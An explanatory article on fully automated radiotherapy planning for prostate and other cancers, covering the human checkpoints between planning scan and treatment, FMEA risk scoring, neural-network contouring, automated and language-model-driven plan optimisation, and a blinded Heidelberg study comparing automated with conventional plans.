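# Fully automated radiotherapy planning and the removal of human checks

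## What happens between the planning scan and the first treatment, and who checks it?

Radiotherapy uses ionising radiation to treat disease, mostly cancer. About half of cancer patients receive it, according to *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022). Usually, a linear accelerator rotates around the patient and delivers X-ray beams from many directions. The beams overlap in the tumour, which therefore receives a higher dose than the healthy tissue along each path. Because every patient's anatomy is different, each needs their own plan, a file that specifies the directions, shapes and intensities of the beams.

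People have long done most of this design work, with computers doing the arithmetic. Software can now do all of it, from the planning scan to the finished plan, without a person doing or checking any step. Such a chain of programs is called a fully automated workflow, and its safety depends a good deal on which errors people catch in the ordinary process. A man whose cancer has not spread beyond the prostate is a convenient example, because his treatment is common and several tests of full automation have used patients like him.

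### From the scan to the plan

After a referral, the patient sees a radiation oncologist, the doctor who decides on the treatment and is responsible for it. The oncologist orders a simulation, a session in which staff choose the patient's treatment position and take the planning CT. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets a minimum standard for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). It suggests that the simulation order include the body part and whether the patient lies face up or face down, along with details that cause trouble later, such as a full or empty bladder, an empty rectum, a pacemaker or earlier radiotherapy. Radiation therapists, called radiographers in British hospitals, confirm the patient's identity and consent, perform the scan and mark the skin so that colleagues can reproduce the position.

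Staff then draw contours, which outline the tumour target and organs on the scan slice by slice. A scan can have a hundred slices, according to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026). Radiographers, clinical scientists or dosimetrists (specialists in designing plans) usually outline the organs at risk, which are healthy organs near the target whose dose must stay under a limit. In prostate treatment, these are mainly the rectum, the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones.

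The oncologist outlines the target itself, called the clinical target volume (CTV), which is the tissue to be treated. Here it includes the prostate and, depending on the risk of spread, the seminal vesicles and pelvic lymph nodes. Soft tissue shows poorly on CT, so oncologists also use other scans when available. *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 patients at Heidelberg University Hospital, of whom ten had magnetic resonance images and five had a PET scan that picks out prostate cancer cells. The planning CT may therefore lack some of the information the oncologist uses to outline the target.

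The prostate shifts as the bladder and rectum fill, and patients don't lie in exactly the same position at every session. Staff allow for this by adding a margin around the CTV, and the enlarged shape is called the planning target volume, or PTV. The oncologist may leave this step to a planner, with written instructions. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) used a directive for prostate plans that specifies a margin of 4 mm towards the back, where the rectum lies, and 6 mm in every other direction. Even small margins add a lot of volume. Adding 6 mm all around a sphere of 68 cubic centimetres, about the median CTV that the Heidelberg oncologists drew, increases its volume to roughly 129 cubic centimetres.

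The prescription gives the total dose in gray (Gy), where one gray is one joule of energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. It also gives the number of fractions, the sessions over which the hospital delivers that dose. One of the two schedules at Heidelberg was 60 Gy in 20 fractions, or 3 Gy a session.

A dosimetrist or a medical physicist now opens the treatment planning system, the software that calculates how a set of beams deposits dose in the patient's body. In the arc treatments common for the prostate, the machine turns while metal leaves reshape the beam. The planner enters goals for the target and the organs, runs a search for leaf positions and intensities that come close to meeting them, reviews the result, changes the priorities and runs the search again. Some goals conflict. For example, the PTV often includes part of the front wall of the rectum, and that tissue cannot receive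 both a full dose and a low one. When the planner cannot meet the goals, Xia and colleagues want a conversation with the oncologist and a written record of the compromise.

To see how close a plan has come, staff read a dose-volume histogram. This is a curve for each structure showing what share of its volume receives at least a given dose. Single points on the curve have short names. D98% is the dose that at least 98% of a volume receives, so it is a test of whether some part of the target has been left cold. The directive in Court and colleagues' study includes these limits:

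| Structure | Measure | Required | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate PTV | D50%, the median dose | 60 Gy, within 1% | – |
| Prostate PTV | D98% | at least 57.0 Gy | – |
| Prostate PTV | D2%, the dose to the hottest 2% | at most 64.2 Gy | at most 63.0 Gy |
| Rectum | share receiving 40 Gy | at most 50% | at most 38% |
| Rectum | share receiving 60 Gy | at most 3% | at most 1% |
| Bladder | share receiving 48 Gy | at most 25% | – |
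| Bladder | share receiving 60 Gy | at most 15% | at most 5% |
| Femoral heads | share receiving 40 Gy | at most 50% | at most 5% |

With a PTV of 129 cubic centimetres, the D98% limit allows about two and a half cubic centimetres to fall below 57 Gy. The histogram doesn't show where that volume is, so reviewers also page through the scan with lines of equal dose drawn over it. A harder problem is that every number in the table depends on a contour. If the PTV is too small or in the wrong place, D98% can be excellent while part of the prostate gets too little dose. Neugebauer and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they compared two sets of plans built on different contours. They judged that comparing the histograms by numbers alone would be biased, so they asked oncologists for structured ratings instead.

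All this took the Heidelberg staff 87 minutes per patient on average: about 20 for the organs, 37 for the oncologist's review and target drawing, and 31 for planning.

### From the plan to the patient

Once the oncologist has approved the plan, it has to leave the planning system. In many hospitals it goes to a separate database, which feeds the treatment machine and records each session. Lack, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *Early detection of potential errors during patient treatment planning*, found many ways data can go wrong around this stage and earlier. For example, a therapist may mistype a record number at the scanner, a slice may drop out of the image set, or a planner may pick a diagnostic CT instead of the planning CT. Their three-site department logged 84 data errors in 2016, of which 35 were wrong patient details. Many of these errors cause delay more than harm, because the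 next system rejects the file. Others get through without warning, such as using the wrong table to convert CT brightness into tissue density, which shifted target coverage by 1–3%.

On the first day the therapists position the patient by his skin marks. They then move the couch by whatever shift the plan specifies, to bring the point the planner chose inside the patient to the isocentre, the fixed point in the room around which the machine rotates. They take an image on the machine, compare it with the planning CT, correct the position and treat. They repeat much the same steps at each later session. Xia and colleagues cite an analysis of the American incident-reporting system in which 15% of reported events involved a wrong isocentre. Because this is a share of the events clinics chose to report, it doesn't give a rate per patient.

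### The checkpoints

At a human checkpoint, work stops until a named person reviews and approves it. The sequence below is fairly complete, though clinics differ in the number and order of their checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Who | What the reviewer has to go on | What remains out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contour approval | Oncologist | Outlines on the CT, other scans, the patient's history | The dose, which does not exist yet |
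| Plan approval | Oncologist | Contours, dose on each slice, histogram | Most technical settings, and the transfer |
| Peer review | Other oncologists, with physicists and dosimetrists | Case history, target volumes, histogram, dose on each slice | The transfer and the set-up |
| Physics plan review | Medical physicist | Plan, prescription, simulation record, second dose calculation | Whether the target contour covers the right tissue |
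| Measurement before delivery | Medical physicist | Dose from the machine to a detector, with no patient present | Errors in contours, margins or prescription |
| Chart check | Radiation therapists | Identity, consent, approvals, set-up notes | The quality of contours and dose |
| Imaging at treatment | Therapists, with the oncologist approving images | The patient's position that day against the planning CT | Most errors already in the plan |
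| Weekly chart review | Medical physicist | Sessions delivered, couch shifts, overrides | Much of the reasoning behind the plan |

Only the oncologists are well placed to judge whether the target is the right piece of anatomy, and for most of the process there is just one of them. Peer review is meant to add a second. Some groups review contours before planning starts, while the University of Mississippi Medical Center holds its conference after the treating oncologist has approved the plan and before the physics checks. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* (Vijayakumar, Duggar and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure there. At least two other physicians attend, each case takes about eight minutes, and the physicians vote. Of 73 complex cases, all already approved by the treating oncologist, 8.2% (about six) went back for replanning and 23.3% had minor changes. It is hard to say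 how many of the six contained an error, because oncologists disagree about target outlines and a vote does not settle who was right.

In physics plan review, the physicist checks that the dose in the plan matches the prescription, that the isocentre agrees with the simulation record, that the planner used the right CT, and that an independent dose calculation comes within 5% of the planning system's. Xia and colleagues aim this review at the plan's integrity and leave others to choose good dose goals. They also deliberately have the therapists repeat the most critical checks, including those of the prescription and isocentre, before the first session.

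Pre-treatment measurement is easy to overrate because it only checks whether the machine delivers the dose the software calculated. A plan based on the wrong contour will still pass if the machine delivers it accurately.

Checks after the first session can only limit the harm from an error. The weekly chart review is due at least once every five fractions, and the first one should include another look at the plan for gross errors. By then, a man on the 20-fraction schedule may have received 15 of his 60 Gy.

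Some institutions also omit checks on the list. *AAPM task group report 275.S* (2023) cites 2015 results in which 82 of 114 responding institutions did an initial physics plan review and 87 did physics checks during treatment.

### Counting steps and scoring risks

Radiotherapy is usually described as taking about 270 steps from consultation to delivery, of which Lack and colleagues attribute around 100 to planning. The total comes from Johns Hopkins University, where Ford and colleagues mapped their own clinic's process as 269 nodes and identified 127 ways it could fail (*Evaluation of Safety in a Radiation Oncology Setting*, 2009). It is best taken as an order of magnitude, because a less detailed map of the same clinic would have had fewer nodes.

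How well a check works is measured by its sensitivity, the share of faulty plans it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound plans it passes. Both matter because a physicist who rejected every plan would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and colleagues would soon ignore the rejections. To measure either, researchers need to know beforehand which plans are faulty, so they run seeded-error studies, in which they plant known errors in test plans and count how many the reviewers find.

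Seeded-error studies are few, and clinics have to set priorities without them. Most use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which came to medicine from military and industrial engineering. A team lists what could go wrong at each step and gives every item three scores from 1 to 10: occurrence (O), severity (S) and lack of detectability (D). The product is the risk priority number:

RPN = O × S × D

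It can run from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

*The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (Huq, Fraass and colleagues, 2016) works through an example with 216 failure modes. Gross contouring errors, such as the wrong organ or the wrong expansion, ranked second. Their average scores were 5.3 for occurrence, 8.4 for severity and 7.9 for detectability. On the group's scale, an occurrence score of 5 means the error happens in fewer than 0.2% of cases, and a 6 means fewer than 0.5%. A detectability score of 8 means that about 15% of such errors go unnoticed. Nine experts each multiplied their own three scores, and the average of those products was 366.

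The scores are expert judgements. The nine raters agreed reasonably well on which failures belonged near the top and bottom, but individual risk numbers across the whole list ranged from 2 to 720. The raters also had to imagine a clinic with no dedicated quality checks, where only later routine steps could expose mistakes. The 7.9 therefore does not directly measure how often a physicist reviewing a plan would miss a bad contour. Huq and colleagues call the lack of measured occurrence and detection rates a major limitation.

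Multiplying the scores creates further problems. The scales are closer to logarithmic than linear, so a failure scored 366 is not twice as dangerous as one scored 183. A rare catastrophe (2 × 10 × 5) also gets the same score, 100, as a constant nuisance (10 × 2 × 5). To handle the second problem, Huq and colleagues also rank failures by severity and give special attention to any with an average severity of 8 or more. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026) points to limitations that other industries found in the risk priority number before medical physicists adopted it.

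Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, give the scores some basis in data by using the fact that physicists often check the same item twice, once before treatment and again in the weekly review. Suppose the first check finds 30 errors of some kind and the second finds 10 that the first missed. If both checks are equally likely to catch an error, each finds two thirds of the errors present, which implies that there were 45 at the start and that both checks missed 5. I assume equal detection rates only to illustrate the calculation, and they may well differ in practice, but even a rough estimate like this is based on recorded errors.

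### One task at a time, or the whole chain

Software already does parts of this work. *ROECSG report* (Sohn, Knill and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 American practitioners. Of the 68 who used AI, 88.2% used it for contouring and 23.5% for treatment planning. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and a conference, so they probably use AI more than the field as a whole. In German-speaking countries, about two thirds of the 163 respondents in *Contouring in transition* (2025) used automatic contouring routinely. Six of the eight English hospital trusts in *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) also had automatic contouring. Even the "conventional" arm at Heidelberg began with organ contours from a neural network, which technologists corrected and an oncologist reviewed.

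Planning software also tends to be adopted one step at a time. The script in *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning* (2026) needs no human planner, but it starts from a complete set of contours, including the CTV and PTV. A person can still look at one program's output before the next program uses it.

This saves minutes at each step but doesn't remove the points where the file waits for someone. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* describes a wait of about two weeks while staff build the plan, compared with the 87 minutes of work at Heidelberg. The figures come from different health services, but if they are roughly typical, the file spends most of those two weeks waiting for somebody. Neugebauer and colleagues' fully automated workflow went from scan to plan in nine minutes, with no one intervening after the start, but they still consider a physician's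 review of the result mandatory.

The larger saving, then, comes from removing the intermediate checks. That leaves the final review, in which an oncologist and a physicist inspect the finished contours and plan. Huq and colleagues advise against relying on a single check to stop errors from many steps, because the patient has no other protection if it misses one, and a lot of work may already have been wasted by the time it catches one. Their advice is based on general reasoning about processes and predates these systems. It is not yet known whether one late inspection can find the errors that several earlier ones used to find, or for which steps it can do so.

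## What does a fully automated workflow do at each step?

The Heidelberg script ran several programs in sequence without pausing for human input, and each program started from the previous one's output, whether or not it was correct.

The table shows the steps of such a workflow for a prostate case. Products differ in detail, but the order is much the same because each step needs the file from the previous one. A voxel is one of the small volume elements that make up the scan.

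| Step | Input | Method | Output | What later steps assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol assignment | Diagnosis, risk group, history | A person picks from a list | A set of stored settings | The patient is a typical case of that kind |
| Request form | The doctor's decision | Menus and typed numbers | Targets, dose, sessions, margins | The entries match what the doctor intended |
| Auto-contouring | Planning CT | A neural network labels each voxel | CTV and organ contours | The outlines follow this patient's anatomy |
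| Margin expansion | CTV and margins | Geometry | PTV | The CTV and the margins are both right |
| Beam set-up | PTV or skin markers | Fixed rules | Isocentre, beam directions, energy | The isocentre is in the right place |
| Auto-planning | Contours, dose goals, beams | Mathematical optimisation | Leaf positions and beam intensities | Good numbers on these contours mean a good treatment |
| Dose calculation | Plan, CT, density table | A physical model of the beam | Dose in every voxel, histogram | The densities and the machine data are right |
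| Export | Plan, contours, dose | DICOM, the standard file format for medical images and plans | Files for the hospital's own systems | The files are complete and belong to this patient |

### From the patient to the beams

Assigning a patient to a protocol takes a click or two and determines many of the treatment settings. *First implementation of full-workflow automation in radiotherapy* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Shanghai with four stored protocols for each kind of treatment. They cover the scan range, the structures to outline and the margin to add, the beam arrangement, and the prescription with its organ limits. For rectal cancer, choosing 25 Gy in five sessions sets a 5 mm margin in every direction and limits the mean dose to each femoral head to 8 Gy. Choosing 50 Gy in 25 sessions sets margins of 5 to 7 mm, depending on direction, and a femoral head limit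 of 20 Gy.

At Heidelberg, a person chose one of two dose schedules and a risk profile, which determined whether the target included the seminal vesicles. Neugebauer and colleagues also excluded men with artificial hips or certain earlier prostate procedures, since these can alter pelvic anatomy. Someone has to do this screening in ordinary use too. In *Feasibility and Clinical Acceptability of Automation-Assisted 3D Conformal Radiotherapy Planning*, a study of cervical cancer planning in a hospital with few resources, a physician decides whether the software suits the case.

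The next program draws the contours, usually with a convolutional neural network trained on scans that doctors have already outlined. A common design is the U-Net, one of several that Chow describes in *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning*. One half of the network compresses the scan to capture the broad arrangement of the organs, the other half restores the full resolution, and direct connections between the halves carry fine detail across. The network labels every voxel, for example as "bladder" or "CTV", and software converts the labels into outlines. Yu and colleagues trained a related network on 195 rectal cancer patients from their own hospital, so its targets reflect how that hospital's doctors draw them.

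The network outlines only the structures on its list. The Heidelberg model's list left out the sigmoid colon and the small bowel, and in eight of the 22 patients one of these lay close enough to the target that somebody had to outline it by hand. An organ without a contour has no dose limit of its own in the later steps. The Heidelberg network also worked from the planning CT alone. Chow considers targets harder to automate than organs because the extent of a tumour depends on clinical interpretation as well as visible boundaries.

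The software expands the margin by moving the surface of the CTV outwards by the specified distances, which involves no learning. In the Shanghai system, it redraws the PTV at once whenever an oncologist edits the CTV. Small changes in the specified distances can matter. For the 68 cubic centimetre sphere used earlier, a 3 mm margin gives a PTV of about 95 cubic centimetres, compared with about 129 for a 6 mm margin.

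Beam set-up also mostly follows fixed rules. The Shanghai software puts the isocentre at the geometric centre of the PTV, assigns the table that converts CT brightness into density, and finds the treatment couch in the image so that the dose calculation can include it. The Heidelberg script always used two full arcs. Simple scripts are enough for much of this work. In *An institutional experience of a scripting‐driven automation*, Momin, Schreibmann and colleagues (2026) automated prescription handling, beam configuration and dose calculation for emergency palliative treatment at Emory University and left the clinical judgements to staff.

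### How software designs the plan

Planning software divides each beam into beamlets, narrow pencils of radiation whose intensities can differ. It then looks for the intensities that come closest to a set of goals. In general form the problem is:

minimise Σₖ wₖ Fₖ(Ax) over all x in X

Here x is the list of beamlet intensities. A is the dose-influence matrix, whose entries each give the dose that one unit of intensity from one beamlet adds to one voxel, so Ax is the dose in every voxel. If a voxel receives 0.5 Gy per unit from one beamlet and 0.2 Gy per unit from another, intensities of 100 and 50 give it 60 Gy. X is the set of intensity lists that satisfy the physical constraints, such as having no negative values. Each Fₖ is a penalty for missing one goal, such as the squared shortfall below 60 Gy in the PTV, and wₖ is the weight of that goal. In arc treatments the software also has to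 find leaf positions, which makes the search harder, but it uses the goals and weights in the same way.

A computer can solve this for x once it has the goals and weights, but the formula doesn't determine which weights lead to a plan an oncologist would want. If the rectum's weight is too high, part of the target gets too little dose, while if it is too low, the rectum gets more than necessary. Auto-planning replaces the human planner's repeated adjustments, and the main methods differ in where the goals come from.

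The simplest method is a template, a fixed list of goals and weights for each type of treatment, which rules can refine. *Replacing manual planning with automatic iterative planning for locally advanced rectal cancer* describes one such program, which starts from finished contours and a prescription. It creates auxiliary structures (extra volumes that help steer the dose), sets up the beams, optimises the plan, calculates the dose and assesses the result before a person reviews it. Templates give consistent plans but work poorly for unusual anatomy, according to Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*.

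Knowledge-based planning adapts the goals to the patient. A statistical model, fitted to a library of earlier plans, relates anatomy to the dose-volume histograms that planners achieved. If a new patient's bladder lies well clear of the target, the model predicts a low dose-volume curve for it, so the optimiser gets a strict goal. The method needs a large library of good plans. A histogram still does not show where in the organ the dose falls.

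Dose prediction supplies that missing information. A network takes the patient's anatomy and predicts a dose for every voxel, based on the plans in its training data. The output looks like a finished dose distribution, but it doesn't specify any beams and may be physically impossible to deliver. For instance, a network might predict a steeper fall in dose at the edge of the target than any real beam can produce.

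A second step, dose mimicking, turns the prediction into a plan. The penalties in the formula now measure how far Ax lies from the predicted dose, and the optimiser searches for deliverable beams whose dose is close to it. The prediction reduces the guesswork about goals, but the optimiser still needs weights. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RadOncGym*, study this step with 12 weights: three for target coverage, seven for organs, one for how quickly the dose falls off around the target and one for the back of the neck.

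The Heidelberg workflow used dose prediction and mimicking in RayStation, a commercial planning system. *Implementation of intelligent All‐in‐one technology in rectal cancer radiotherapy* (Zhai, Wang and Hu, 2025) describes a hybrid version, in which the optimiser works from both a predicted dose and fixed clinical goals. Prediction is most reliable when the new patient resembles earlier ones. At Heidelberg, the target contour overlapped an organ in three patients. Nobody had adapted the planning model to handle this conflict, and the reviewing oncologists rejected all three automated plans.

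After optimisation, the planning system calculates the final dose. Yu and colleagues' software also scales the plan so that 97% of the PTV receives the full prescribed dose, regardless of what the PTV contains. The system then writes the contours, plan and dose to DICOM files.

### The Radiation Planning Assistant

The Radiation Planning Assistant is a web-based system from the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, built for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, where oncologists, physicists and planners are scarce. A clinic uploads a CT scan and a request, and the website returns contours and a plan. The developers have automated more of the planning process over several years, and the current prototype has little in common with the early version.

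Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019), in *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, describe the early version for cervical cancer, which did not outline the tumour. A physician's plan directive gave the treatment site and prescription, and staff approved the directive and the CT before the run. An algorithm then located three markers on the patient's skin to find the isocentre. Another outlined the pelvic bones by deforming several previously outlined scans to fit the new one. The software projected the bones into the view from each of four beams and used bony landmarks to place the beam edges. It then calculated the dose and adjusted the relative strength of the beams until the dose was even. A physician reviewed the plan as a PDF, and the system released the plan files once the physician approved it.

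Kisling and colleagues divided this process into 30 steps in four groups: the CT session, the directive, plan creation and plan approval. Only plan creation was entirely automatic. The plans were simple, and a physician could use a single document to compare the edges of four beams with the bones.

By 2024 neural networks had replaced the older bone-outlining method, and the Assistant could also plan breast, head-and-neck and whole-brain treatments. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Radiotherapy Contouring and Planning to Improve Global Access* (Court, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes two workflows. In the one-step workflow, used for simpler beam arrangements, the physician made selections at the start and reviewed everything at the end. Arc treatments, which fit the dose tightly to the target, used a two-step workflow that stopped partway for the physician's input. For a head-and-neck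 cancer, the physician first chose which lymph node regions to treat, and the software outlined those regions and the healthy organs. The physician then drew the visible tumour and the highest-dose target, corrected the other contours and approved them all before planning began.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the Assistant in May 2023. Two years later, MD Anderson was still not marketing it, according to the presentation *The Radiation Planning Assistant* (Court, 2025). The presentation also lists Varian as a funder of the project. Varian makes Eclipse, the planning system that calculates the Assistant's doses. Clinical use had begun by early 2025, since Court, Smit and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it had lasted more than a year (*Leveraging large language models for heuristic usability assessment of medical software*, 2026). The clinical version uses neural networks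 for contours and knowledge-based planning for arcs.

The prototype in Court and colleagues' margin study goes further, and clinics do not yet use it. It handles prostate and cervical cancer from scan to arc plan in one run. For a prostate patient, the user uploads the CT and enters three kinds of information in the service request:

- the targets, such as the prostate, the near and far parts of the seminal vesicles, and the pelvic lymph nodes;
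- the prescription, meaning the total dose and the number of sessions;
- the PTV margins.

Any clinical user can complete the form, but a user with radiation oncologist rights must approve it. Some fields open only when an earlier entry makes them relevant, and every number must lie within a permitted range. This excludes absurd values, but plausible wrong ones can still get through. Court and colleagues planned test cases with 66 Gy where the directive required 60 Gy, and with margins of 3 mm where it required 4 to 6 mm.

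After the approval, the prototype draws the contours, adds the margins and designs the plan without stopping. For cervical arc treatments, this removes a check that Court, Aggarwal and colleagues had required two years earlier. A physician had to review, edit and approve the target before planning could start, because automatically drawn targets for such closely fitted plans may need editing. Better networks may have reduced that need, but the margin study was not designed to test contour quality.

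With the clinical version, the clinic downloads the contours and plan as DICOM files, imports them into its own planning system and recalculates the dose for its own treatment machine. The planner and oncologist can still make changes, and the plan then goes through the clinic's normal review. Recalculation can expose differences between the Assistant's beam data and the local machine's, but it uses the same contours, so it cannot reveal a target drawn in the wrong place.

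### Scan, plan and first treatment in one visit

All-in-one treatment fits the whole process into one appointment. The machine in Yu and colleagues' study, made by the Chinese company United Imaging Healthcare, has a diagnostic CT scanner mounted behind the linear accelerator. The patient lies on one couch, which moves about two metres between the scanner and the treatment position.

Therapists position the patient and start the scan. The software outlines the target and organs, and an oncologist reviews and corrects them. The software then sets up a plan with stored goals, and a physicist checks the isocentre, density table and other settings. While the optimiser runs, the couch moves the patient to the treatment position and a therapist marks the isocentre on the skin for later sessions. The physicist reviews the finished plan and the oncologist approves it. A therapist compares a new image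 with the planning CT, and treatment starts. During delivery, a detector behind the patient measures the radiation that comes through, and software compares it with the expected dose.

For the first ten patients, all with rectal cancer, the time from the start of the scan to the end of treatment averaged 23.2 minutes. Correcting the target and evaluating the plan took most of that time. The oncologist spent three to eight minutes editing each target and did not change the organ contours. None of the plans needed another optimisation.

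Despite the paper's title, this is not a fully automated workflow as defined here. An oncologist, a physicist and two therapists took part throughout, and the process stopped for them several times. Yu and colleagues automated the work between these checkpoints, along with the transfer of files and couch positions. One session lasted 30 minutes because the oncologist, who had already reviewed the target contour once, changed it again when looking at the plan after the optimiser had finished.

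Zhai and colleagues came closer to testing the workflow without people. They reran contouring and planning, with no human edits, for 117 rectal cancer patients whom the same Shanghai hospital had already treated with the all-in-one process. No patient received the unedited plans.

Other groups have also tried the machine. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026), from the European radiotherapy society's annual congress, describes 20 rectal cancer patients at Peking University Third Hospital, with a median time of 37.5 minutes. At ASTRO, the American radiation oncology society, another group presented ten cases of spinal cord compression, an emergency in which the usual days of preparation are a serious drawback.

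The Peking group is also trying to predict which patients might need only what it calls weak supervision. A plan earns 60 points for meeting two compulsory goals, which require at least 95% of each of two PTVs to receive its prescribed dose, and up to 40 more from a 16-item checklist. It needs 85 points to qualify for weak supervision. This is a sensible way to sort plans by dose quality, but a high score is weak grounds for skipping contour review because the coverage figures depend on the PTV contour.

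### Language models in the planner's chair

Researchers have also used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to choose the optimiser's settings. In each round, a program sends the model the current doses, the clinical goals and the results of earlier attempts as text. The model, which does not calculate dose itself, returns new goals or weights. The ordinary optimiser then runs with these settings, and the program sends the new results back to the model. An AI system that acts in a loop like this is usually called an agent.

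Yang and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Eclipse in this way. A separate tool did the arithmetic. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping exact calculation separate from text generation. Yang's team replanned 20 head-and-neck cases, using the contours and prescriptions from the patients' clinical plans. The agent's plans fitted the high-dose target more closely than the human plans, spared the organs about as well, and gave the salivary glands less dose on average. The lower salivary gland dose may be partly because physicians had sometimes set no numerical limit for these glands and the human planners had concentrated on other organs.

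"Zero-shot" in the paper's title means that the model saw no earlier plans. Its prompt did include some of a planner's expertise, as written guidance on what each setting does and which ranges are sensible. Removing the guidance raised the average maximum dose to the spinal cord and a 5 mm margin around it from 44.5 Gy to 48.9 Gy. The clinical plans averaged 44.9 Gy.

*Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent called SAGE on 41 past patients at Henry Ford Health in Detroit. Each had a single brain metastasis and had received 18 Gy in one session. The contours and beam arrangement came from each patient's clinical plan. SAGE ran up to ten rounds and stopped early if a plan met every goal. If none did, it kept the best one. A physicist then accepted the plan or sent it back once with a standard request to fit the dose more tightly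 to the target.

The team compared a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, with a model that doesn't. Plans from the reasoning model covered a median of 96.8% of the PTV, against 96.5% for the human plans and 96.2% for the other model. The reasoning model's plans did not differ significantly from the human plans in coverage, maximum dose, fit to the target or dose fall-off around it, though a study of 41 patients could have missed small differences. The reasoning model also gave a significantly lower dose to the right cochlea, part of the inner ear, but not to the left one. There is no obvious reason for an advantage on only one side, so this result deserves little weight until another group repeats it.

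Nusrat and colleagues argue that people can audit the model's written reasoning. A script found 457 passages in which the reasoning model checked a limit before acting, and none from the other model. But the script searched for phrases such as "would exceed", which a model that writes out its steps will naturally use more often. The two models also differed in developer and size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The reasoning model produced 25 replies that the software could not read, compared with 122 from the other model.

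Miao and colleagues had an agent set the 12 dose-mimicking weights for 60 head-and-neck patients, each with ten different predicted doses. A fast approximate model scored every proposal, and the agent could request only three full optimisations per case. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the average violation of the clinical dose limits fell by 0.61 Gy compared with leaving all weights at 1. Because the average covers up to ten limits, the total reduction can be about 6 Gy. The best conventional search method achieved a 0.23 Gy reduction with three optimisations and 0.65 Gy with 16, but the longer search took about two hours per case, compared with 27 minutes for the agent. Another conventional method achieved 0.48 Gy when it could make many more quick trials before its three full optimisations. The language model's main advantage in this test was therefore that it needed fewer full optimisations.

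All three studies began with finished contours and a prescription. The agents replaced the planner's adjustments within one step of the workflow, and no experiment tested whether an agent would detect an incorrect contour or prescription.

### Where people remain

In every system described so far, staff still act at the start and end of the process. The systems differ more in whether anyone can stop it in between.

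| System | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg workflow | Staff screen the patient and choose risk profile and dose schedule | Nobody | Oncologist reviews contours and dose |
| Assistant, 2019 version | Staff approve the directive and CT | Nobody | Physician approves the PDF, then the clinic reviews the plan |
| Assistant, two-step route | User submits the request and CT | Physician edits and approves the contours | Physician and clinic review the plan |
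| Assistant, end-to-end prototype | User enters targets, dose and margins; oncologist approves them | Nobody | Clinic reviews contours and plan |
| All-in-one treatment | Staff prepare and select the protocols | Oncologist corrects contours; physicist checks settings | Physicist and oncologist review the plan; therapist checks position |
| SAGE | Clinical case supplies contours, beams and prescription | Nobody | Physicist accepts the plan or returns it |

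The entries made before the run specify which tissue to treat, how much dose it should get and how much allowance to make for movement. Software can check that these entries are possible, but it cannot tell from the CT alone whether they match what the doctor intended. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* identifies three approval points in the Assistant where accuracy is essential: the service request, the CT and the contours. The service request and the CT are approved before planning in every version, but in the end-to-end prototype the contours are not approved until the end.

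The reviewer at the end of the workflow has to judge both the anatomy and the dose. Neugebauer and colleagues propose that the physician look at the contours first and turn to the dose only if they are acceptable. If a contour is wrong, the physician corrects it and the software makes a new plan. If the contours are right but the dose is not, a planner takes over with conventional methods. Contour approval remains a separate decision, but it comes after the plan has been made. Correcting a contour therefore requires another short planning run, and the physician has to spot the error first.

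## How good are the plans that these workflows make?

Oncologists usually accept about 85% to 95% of the plans that automated workflows produce. The main figures come from three studies reported in 2026. They are hard to compare because the reviewers applied different standards, and in one study physicians had reviewed the contours before the software made a plan.

### Two plans for each patient at Heidelberg

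The Heidelberg study is small, but it tested the whole workflow. Neugebauer and colleagues took 22 consecutive eligible patients from 2024. Staff made each man's conventional plan before running the script, so that the automated plan couldn't influence them. Oncologists who hadn't drawn that patient's target then rated both plans under random names, without knowing which was automated. "Acceptable" meant they would approve the plan for treatment but would prefer minor changes, and "unacceptable" meant it might harm the outcome.

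| Item rated | Conventional: good / acceptable / unacceptable | Automated: good / acceptable / unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Target contour | 14 / 8 / 0 | 10 / 10 / 2 |
| Rectum contour | 21 / 1 / 0 | 15 / 5 / 2 |
| Bladder contour | 22 / 0 / 0 | 17 / 4 / 1 |
| Target coverage | 19 / 3 / 0 | 22 / 0 / 0 |
| Rectum sparing | 20 / 2 / 0 | 16 / 6 / 0 |
| Whole plan | 17 / 4 / 1 | 12 / 7 / 3 |

The reviewers accepted 19 of the 22 automated plans (86%) and 21 of the 22 conventional ones (95%). With so few patients, the true acceptance rate for automated plans could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 97%. When the oncologists had to choose a plan for each patient, they picked the conventional one 11 times and the automated one four times, judged the two equivalent six times and rejected both once. If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would occur by chance about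 12% of the time.

Neugebauer and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the size of the automated targets, and partly to slightly weaker sparing of the rectum. The median automated CTV was 54.2 cubic centimetres, compared with 68.3 for the oncologists' CTVs. In the median case, the automated contour covered 77% of the oncologist's. Reviewers sometimes found the automated contours too short at the lower end of the prostate or at the base of the seminal vesicles.

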